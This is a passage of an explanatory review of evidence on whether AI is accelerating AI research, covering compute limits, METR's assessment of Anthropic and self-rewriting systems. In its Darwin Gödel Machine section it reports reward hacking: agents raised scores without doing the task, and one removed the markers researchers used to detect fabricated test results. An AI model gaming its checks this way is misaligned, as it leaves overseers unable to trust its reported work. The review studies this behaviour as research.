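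Ho and Whitfill think experiments would now be more useful than further modelling. A laboratory could randomly assign different compute budgets to its researchers and compare what they discover. It could also check how often an algorithm that works in small training runs still works in large ones, though only a company with enough compute to train a leading model could do this properly. If small runs were a reliable guide, AI researchers could learn a great deal from a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest starting with a much cheaper survey, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

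### Algorithms that need large training runs

A fixed supply of chips could also limit how much a discovery helps. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested improvements made training 7.9 times more efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

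Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes. Most improvements save about the same share of compute in small and large runs, but switching from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the type behind today's language models, saved a larger share in larger runs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated the gain at 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data contributed another 3.7-fold, and it also mattered more in larger runs. All the other improvements they could account for came to only about 2.6-fold.

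Much of what looks like steady progress in algorithms may therefore come from using a few good ideas in larger and larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of transformers that grow in size but keep the same design. Their efficiency appears to rise by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with a simpler transformer.

For the research loop, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case. The usual assumption is that capability (C) equals algorithmic efficiency (A) multiplied by training compute (T), so a doubling of either doubles capability. In the extreme case,

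C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is whichever of the two is smaller. Suppose T is fixed at 100. Raising A from 25 to 50 doubles C from 2,500 to 5,000, and raising it to 100 doubles C again to 10,000. But if A then rises to 200, min(A, T) is still 100 and C stays at 10,000. The better algorithms become useful only when the laboratory gets more training compute. If T also rose to 200, C would jump to 40,000. Until then the loop stalls, because further discoveries don't produce better AI researchers.

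This obstacle makes the shortage of compute for experiments worse, because an idea that helps only in large runs may look unremarkable in a small one. A laboratory that relies on small runs could discard its best ideas.

Cunningham and colleagues also reply that developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because their training runs kept getting larger, which gave them little reason to look for the best way of using a fixed amount of compute. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have every reason to look for one, as some university laboratories already do. Economists call such a shift directed technical change. Nobody knows how many discoveries of that kind are available. The evidence for the brake also has a large gap, because Gundlach and colleagues' models had at most 29 million weights, and the 352-fold figure assumes that the pattern continues up to much larger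 ones. Their study also stops at 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

### Data

Better algorithms may also matter less than better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Some of that progress came from filtering pretraining text, which they regard as a one-time gain. More recently, developers have spent heavily on practice tasks for the later stages of training, and the supply of these tasks may be easier to expand.

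Ho and Whitfill say that evidence for Millidge's view could make them think an explosion less likely but wouldn't rule one out. AI can filter text, check answers and invent new problems, so producing data could become part of the loop. This should work best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. For much other work, experience from deployment may be the only good source of data.

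Gundlach and colleagues didn't test data directly. They note that most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, though the makers of one newer collection report a tenfold gain. Both figures are small next to the 22,000-fold gain up to 2023, so data quality of this kind is unlikely to explain most of it. It could explain more of the progress since then.

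### The parts of research that AI does badly

If AI does 90 per cent of a research project instantly and people take as long as before over the rest, the project will take a tenth of the time, and improving the automated part further can't shorten it. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) applies similar reasoning to science in general. In his model, the gain from AI in any field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

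The limit rises as AI takes over more tasks. If the share of tasks that only people can do falls from 10 per cent to 5, the maximum speed-up rises from tenfold to twentyfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore treats cheaper AI labour and a smaller human share as separate effects of better technology. Cheaper AI labour soon stops helping if the human share stays the same.

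In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is automating engineering and will automate basic model research, but he thinks the remaining tasks will be hard to automate. He expects losses at every stage to keep the overall trend closer to linear than exponential. AI agents do well when they have a single number to improve, such as a model's error on a test set, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. A lower error also doesn't guarantee a more useful model. Lambert estimates that more than 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, which developers must gain without making the model worse at something else.

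Lambert also expects little from very large teams of agents. A researcher who goes from writing code by hand to directing three or four agents gains a lot. Some people can find useful work for 30 or 40 agents a day, but few could think of 300 or 400 tasks. AI managers could assign the work instead, but Lambert thinks they would soon run out of tasks too, because similar models tend to propose similar solutions.

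The third loss in Lambert's account comes from the organisation around the models. People will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of compute, and they are unlikely to give all of it to an experiment that runs without them. Lambert thinks this will slow research only slightly, but that it matters to anyone worried about losing control. Politics outside the laboratory could slow research more. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

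Lambert's argument is strongest about judgement, but AI's judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. The advances in mathematics that led Patel to shorten his forecast are also evidence against the idea that AI can only refine existing work. Still, a proof is much easier to check than a claim that a new training method will produce a more useful model, so success in mathematics doesn't fully answer Lambert's argument.

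### Low-hanging fruit, ceilings and growth spurts

AI agents might do useful research on their own and still run out of things they can find. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent improving an algorithm to a robot picking apples. The robot quickly clears the branches it can reach, and a second robot of the same height adds little. Their forum post, *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, says that one agent can be as good as one human, but two agents are not as good as two humans. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimated that the agents of March 2026 could advance an optimisation problem about as far as a month of professional effort would. After that, the agents needed a stronger model or better tools.

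In a METR test described by Cunningham and colleagues, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements for less, but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The result comes from a single run on one task.

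If the apple-picking model is right, each new generation of models brings a single jump in progress, and running more copies adds little to it. The loop could still accelerate if the jumps grew or came closer together, so the time between generations, which Ord emphasises, would matter even more. The current limits of agents are therefore better evidence against an explosion from more copies than against one from better models.

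Some algorithms also have little room left for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out basic operations on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50 per cent of the maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still improve a lot.

Even without such a ceiling, the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect would fade. If training has two necessary steps whose compute costs add together, overall efficiency follows

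1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose again that the two steps use equal resources at first, but AI can improve only the second. A 1 per cent gain in A₂ then raises overall efficiency by about 0.5 per cent. After A₂ has improved tenfold, the second step uses only an eleventh of the total resources, and another 1 per cent gain raises overall efficiency by 0.09 per cent. A loop that started with a strength of 1.2, above the threshold of 1, would by then have weakened to about 0.2. It would recover only if AI learned to improve the first step too.

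Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making finished models run faster, and least in designing new types of network. Rapid progress in easily checked work would therefore be weak evidence that runaway gains had begun across the whole research loop.

### Is the present loop far too weak?

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that AI's results are impressive but returns are diminishing sharply, and that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may therefore be needed just to keep progress from slowing.

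Naam bases his view of how strong the loop is on a model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their own rough calculation finds a much smaller shortfall than his. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They set the return to research effort at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been tripling every year. On their scale, capability rises by about 6.5 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in efficiency. The loop would then sustain itself if each extra ECI point raised research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

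They estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic staff said that AI made them four times as productive. The models had gained 16 ECI points since February 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so a fourfold rise works out to about 9 per cent per point. That would put the loop at roughly 0.6 of the strength it needs. Naam's estimate implies only 0.1 to 0.2. On the same assumptions, his range would mean that research effort grew to between 1.3 and 1.6 times its starting level over those 16 points.

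The gap between 1.3 and 4 is well within the uncertainty about how much AI helps. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it measures the productivity of staff, who are only one input to research. Both points favour Naam's position. But an average over 16 points may hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, and they expect the effect of each further point to keep growing. The loop could therefore be much closer to the threshold now, even if it is well below it on average.

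Naam allows that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, is agnostic about whether there will be an intelligence explosion. When introducing the essay, he argued that AI would probably soon be far better than people at most things even without one. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) questions whether an explosion is the right focus for the debate about AI safety.

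### How much progress could fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden try to account for these limits together. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. Their simulation begins when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They assume that compute stays fixed from then on and that nobody pauses the work for safety or legal checks.

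They ran the simulation many times with different values for four uncertain quantities:

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Return to research effort | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of pace from doubling the AI workforce | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimate of the initial speed-up comes mainly from surveys and simple models. Five AI researchers' answers imply that software progress would be about ten times faster, and other methods gave estimates of 5 to 28 times for similar systems. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central estimate, partly because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

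Davidson and Houlden derive their return of 1.2 from the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. Using adjustments like those of Eth and Davidson, they raise it to about 4, then lower it to 3 because experiment compute would not be growing. They cut it again, to 1.7, because researchers could no longer find algorithms suited to ever-larger hardware. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because they expect improvements to have become harder to find by the time AI can do all the research.

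The room for improvement is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden guess that training the first fully automated researchers will take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. They add a further factor of between 10,000 and 10 billion for ways AI could learn more efficiently than people. In the simulation, the return falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. They warn that nobody should trust the exact results.

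The 60 per cent figure depends less on runaway growth than it may seem to. Davidson and Houlden assume that software and compute have each recently supplied half of AI progress. With compute fixed, three years of overall progress therefore requires six years of software progress. An initial sixfold speed-up would deliver that in a year without any further acceleration, and about 60 per cent of the initial speed-ups they sampled are at least that large. Acceleration matters much more for the extreme outcomes. They put the chance of ten years of overall progress within four months at 12 per cent. Software progress would have to average 60 times today's pace, nearly twice the highest initial speed-up they allow.

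Their treatment of compute is the most doubtful part. The simulation sets σ at 1. At 0.5, the value in the last row of the earlier table, 900 times as much AI labour would less than double research effort, and the initial speed-up would fall below the bottom of their range. Even with σ at 1, they cut the return by only a quarter because experiment compute doesn't grow, while Ho and Whitfill's calculation would cut it by two-thirds. Applying the larger cut, and keeping the other adjustments in proportion, would lower the middle estimate of the return from 1.2 to about 0.5.

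Each doubling of software would then take about 23 per cent longer than the last. With an initial eightfold speed-up, the first doubling would take 11 days, but the laboratory would complete only about ten doublings in the first year. By Davidson and Houlden's measure, that is about 1.3 years of overall AI progress, compared with about four years if the initial pace had continued. A company that kept adding chips would progress faster, because it could train larger models and its AI researchers could run more experiments.

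## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

People still direct the research at leading laboratories, but AI does much of the work. The most detailed outside study of how much this speeds up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had until late 2025, and that AI was probably the main cause. The numbers laboratories publish about their own work are often much larger, such as eight times as much code per engineer. But most measure only one step in research, and speeding up one step may not make the next model arrive much sooner.

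### Code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before the company first released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much faster people work. If AI takes over 80 of the 100 lines that a team writes each day, its share is 80 per cent but output is unchanged. If AI instead adds 400 lines to the team's own 100, its share is still 80 per cent, but the team produces five times as much code. The amount of code is more informative, though Anthropic says that an eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it reflects the quantity of code rather than its quality.

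Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research as a whole. If each line is as good and as concise as before, then under standard economic models, coding agents alone would more than double a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree. As a simple illustration, suppose that coding and all other research work matter equally, and that output is the square root of their product. Eight times the code then raises output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If AI uses two lines where a person would have used one, the useful increase in code is only fourfold, and output doubles.

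Evidence from ordinary software companies suggests that much of the gain in coding productivity does not lead to more finished software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Code review also became a bottleneck at Anthropic.

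### Research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and some used as much as $23,000.

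A rough estimate of the speedup from such a success rate assumes that these tasks make up all of a researcher's work, that tasks the agent completes take no human time, and that tasks it fails take as long as before. Under these assumptions, a success rate of 23 per cent would make the researcher 1.3 times as fast, and 46 per cent would make them 1.85 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since failed attempts may still save time, or smaller, since someone has to check the results and choose the next task.

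OpenAI made a similar point when it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its September post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with measures such as the number of experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports the company's claim that agents did three days' work for every day its researchers worked. That would amount to four times as much research only if an agent's day of work were worth as much as a person's and the laboratory had enough chips to run the extra experiments.

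Anthropic also gives each new model the same exercise, which is to make a program that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

In a second, more open-ended test, Anthropic asked teams of Claude agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

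In both tests the agents had a score to improve. It is harder to test how well they choose what to work on. Mythos Preview made the better research decision 64 per cent of the time in Anthropic's comparison with human researchers. But Anthropic had picked 129 moments when a researcher was about to take a detour, so the human choices were worse than usual, and the judge was another Claude model that could see how the session had turned out. The 64 per cent is therefore less informative than the improvement since November 2025, when the best model scored 51 per cent.

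METR's own tests suggest that AI models' judgement still lags behind their other capabilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's capability tests with longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

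Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a similar gap in the companies' own data. Estimates from benchmark scores of the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Benchmark tasks usually come with complete instructions and an automatic check, while a task inside a company may depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. The comparison is good evidence against using benchmark scores to measure how much research AI can do alone. It is weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up research, because agents that can only do short tasks may still save researchers a great deal of time.

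### What researchers say about their own productivity

Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October, staff in informal polls on the company's messaging system put the average gain from its best internal model at about 12 times. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

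Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that if the gain were truly fourfold, Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI at all and technical staff who all worked four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. The author considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

People who correctly estimate how much faster they work with AI may also misjudge what that speed is worth. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. One reason for such a difference is that AI makes it easy to do things that were previously not worth the effort. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four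 years. Anthropic had long put off this kind of work, so the fixes were presumably worth less to it than four years of an engineer's time.

Experiments are a better guide than surveys, but they have become difficult to run. In a METR trial with data from February to June 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20 per cent slower, even though the developers believed the tools had made them faster. METR began a second trial that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the second trial's results are unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they would have to do some tasks without AI, and AI probably helped these developers a lot. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. Developers who ran several agents at once could not accurately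 report how long each task had taken.

In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company for relying on a staff survey. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options, the framing of the questions and the counting of a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models in question was very low, but thought the survey was weak evidence for this. It recommended that Anthropic report other kinds of evidence that could reveal a change earlier.

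### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR got access to such evidence later that year. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work and could refuse individual requests for data. METR did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models and relied on the company's records of their scores.

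The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted each model's score against time, dating unreleased models from the day most employees could first use them, and compared the slope before and after October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. An earlier estimate that excluded the newest internal models was about 1.7, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

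The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. An index like the AECI has no natural unit, so its scale depends on assumptions about the relative difficulty of the test questions. If analysts assume the hardest questions are much harder than the rest, a model that begins to answer them gains more points, and recent progress looks faster. METR found that most alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

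The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to how fast Anthropic was improving.

Most of the METR team settled on "around twice" after weighing the benchmarks together with evidence they could not publish. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Their conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, and models might be improving more slowly at work that is hard to grade. This restriction is easily lost when news reports such as AP's (2026) say that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

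METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

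Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic could redact anything not public, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of the most important claims in the assessment, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

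Anthropic had earlier been more cautious in public than in private. In August, it said in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that it might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

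### Other explanations for the acceleration

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a different explanation soon after METR published. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains by trial and error to work through problems at length. Nobody credited AI agents, which were not yet good enough to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their pace of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company's progress has therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

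This fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with the view that AI accounted for 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, unless the other causes faded as AI's effect grew. A late switch to a better training method would raise the pace once and then hold it steady, whereas if AI is the cause, the pace should keep rising as the models improve. One year of noisy scores is too short to distinguish between these explanations.

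Another possibility is that a single unusually good model accounts for part of the rise. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart and found that the scores also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. The jump might reflect a larger model, and the faster pace afterwards might reflect the use of that model in research. METR had argued against a jump alone, but its data don't rule out a jump followed by faster progress.

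OpenAI has published results from testing how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predicted text from its own codebase that they had not seen in training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast.

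OpenAI measured these errors after pretraining, before the models had any reasoning training, so a late switch to reasoning training can't directly explain the change. Larger training runs could explain it, because they also reduce prediction error, and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic but not at OpenAI. Models that get better at predicting OpenAI's code may not improve as much at other work. Together, the two companies' data are stronger evidence that progress has sped up than that AI is the reason.

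### Why twice the pace need not be self-sustaining

A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research can double the pace of progress and still depend on adding people and chips. Suppose hiring and new chips bring a certain gain in efficiency each year, and every gain leads to another half as large. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 times the original gain. Progress is twice as fast as it would be without the loop as long as staff and chips keep growing at the same rate. Once they stop growing, each round of gains is smaller than the last and progress slows.

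Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that for AI improvement to sustain itself, each ECI point would have to add about 15 per cent to research effort. Tripling efficiency is equivalent to gaining about seven ECI points, so a gain of that size would have to triple research effort.

Their estimate of the actual figure spreads the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over 16 points. Because the gains multiply, the average uses a natural logarithm:

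ln 4 ÷ 16 = 1.39 ÷ 16 = 0.087, or about 9 per cent

At this rate, seven points would nearly double research effort. If staff were only twice as productive, the rate would be ln 2 ÷ 16, or about 4 per cent. Since the staff probably overestimated their gains, 9 per cent is close to an upper limit for the average, but we can infer little from it about the latest models.

METR's assessment suggests that newer AI models speed up research more than earlier ones did. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's figures imply AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as before. They argue that the boost to software research from each ECI point must have been rising recently. They also note that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive, since employees are only one input.

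A rough calculation can put this on the same scale as the 9 per cent. According to dprkay, METR's recent trend is 29 AECI points a year, which implies about 15 a year before the break. On Cunningham and colleagues' scale, a yearly tripling of efficiency accounts for about seven of those 15 points. The calculation assumes that compute supplied the other half and has continued to do so at the same rate. It also assumes that AI made overall progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026 and 1.7 times as fast in November, as in one of Lifland and colleagues' forecasts. On these assumptions, software progress went from 1.4 to 2.4 times its old pace in six months, while the models gained about 14.5 points.

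The extra research effort this took depends on λ, the exponent for duplicated effort. With λ at 0.5, a laboratory needs four times the effort to double its pace, so raising the pace from 1.4 to 2.4 takes 2.9 times the effort. Faster progress also used up easy ideas sooner. By November, efficiency was about 1.6 times as high as it would have been at the old pace, and with a return of 1 this requires another 1.6 times the effort. Multiplying the two factors, research effort would have risen almost fivefold, or about 11 per cent per point.

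| λ | Extra research effort per point, May to November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 16% |

The threshold is about 15 per cent, so METR's findings are consistent with a loop at half the threshold or just above it. The calculation assumes that a point on Anthropic's index is equivalent to a point on Epoch's, and it depends on METR's guess about AI's share. A smaller acceleration, such as the 1.4 for all developers, would lower every figure in the table. The 9 per cent may well be out of date, but the new evidence is too imprecise to give a better number.

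Laboratories could narrow the range considerably by publishing more data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among staff, data and the different uses of compute, and what share of their technical advances AI produces. Outsiders have to estimate efficiency from cruder measures. One is the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, at predicting text, which has fallen by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5 per year.

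### Systems that rewrite themselves

Data from a whole laboratory mix the effects of AI with those of hiring, chips and money. Researchers can isolate the self-improvement loop by letting a system modify itself and checking whether it gets better at modifying itself.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own code. The agent consists of a language model and the software around it, such as the tools for editing files and the procedure for checking an answer. In each round, the system picks an earlier version of the agent, favouring versions that scored well and those it has rarely tried to improve. That version examines a record of its failures, proposes a change and writes the code for it. The system then tests the new agent on programming problems and, if it still works, adds it to an archive that later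 rounds can choose from. Keeping every working version lets the system return to one that looked mediocre but turns out to be a good starting point.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, and from 14 to 31 per cent on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. Agents improved less in a comparison where the original agent made all the changes and improved agents never worked on their successors. Agents that were better at programming therefore seemed to be better at improving agents, which a self-improving research loop requires.

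The experiment doesn't show that the improvements would continue. The language model inside the agent stayed the same, so the system could improve only the software around it. This is the kind of short loop that Ord expects to run out of improvements if nothing else changes. A single run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. The agents also sometimes improved their scores without doing the task. When the researchers tried to stop agents from making up results for tests they had never run, one got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect made-up results.

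AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind also presented in 2025, can affect the underlying model. People supply a program and an automatic way to score it. Google's Gemini models propose changes, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the basis for further changes. AlphaEvolve made an important kernel in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. It also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

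Gemini had therefore helped to speed up its own training, but the effect was small. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 1 per cent saving equals about three days of progress. Google DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said that each cycle of this feedback loop took months. The loop would have to produce many more such discoveries per generation, or much larger ones, to noticeably increase the overall pace of progress.

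## How a deployed model could keep learning

Continual learning would make the language model itself better at its work, which neither AlphaEvolve nor the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from the first half of 2026, argues that a model's weights and its context window both exceed human memory, but that nothing passes from the context window to the weights. It compares such a model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories and can follow a conversation but can't form new memories.

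A year's work is far too large for the context window. Suppose an AI doing an office job reads and writes 20,000 tokens an hour (a token is a word or part of one). In 2,000 working hours it would process 40 million tokens, forty times what fits in a window of 1 million. The window would be full after 50 hours, early in the second week. At the essay's estimate of 128,000 tokens for a 300-page book, the year's record would fill more than 300 books. To benefit from all of it, the AI would need a much larger window, a good way to condense or search the record, or a way to store it in the weights.

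### Longer context

Enlarging the context window does not change the model itself. The model reads the whole record as text, and can use it later only if someone saves the text and loads it again. The main drawback is the computation required. A standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so reading a text forty times as long takes about 1,600 times as many comparisons, and forty times as much memory to hold the intermediate results. More efficient designs reduce both.

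Models can learn a lot within one context window. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 puts them in unfamiliar environments and measures how many actions they need to work out what to do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out a solution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 99.9 per cent. R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, apparently about the same test, reports a near-perfect score only with custom adaptations, so the software around the model seems to matter a lot. Either way, a model with fixed weights can pick up new rules from very little experience, though these results don't show whether it can do so over months of work.

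### Notes and retrieval

Most systems that seem to remember their users write text down and read it back later. A coding agent may load a file of project instructions at the start of each session. When its context window fills up, it replaces the record of hours of work with a summary a few thousand tokens long, a process developers call compaction. Chatbots keep a short profile of each user. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches a store of documents and puts the relevant passages into the context.

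All these methods need little storage, and what they store is easy to inspect or correct. They fail when the summary leaves out something that matters, or when the search misses it. Fitting the year's 40 million tokens into one window would mean discarding at least 39 of every 40. Retrieval avoids that, but the software has to identify which old episode is relevant to the present problem, and the two may share almost no words.

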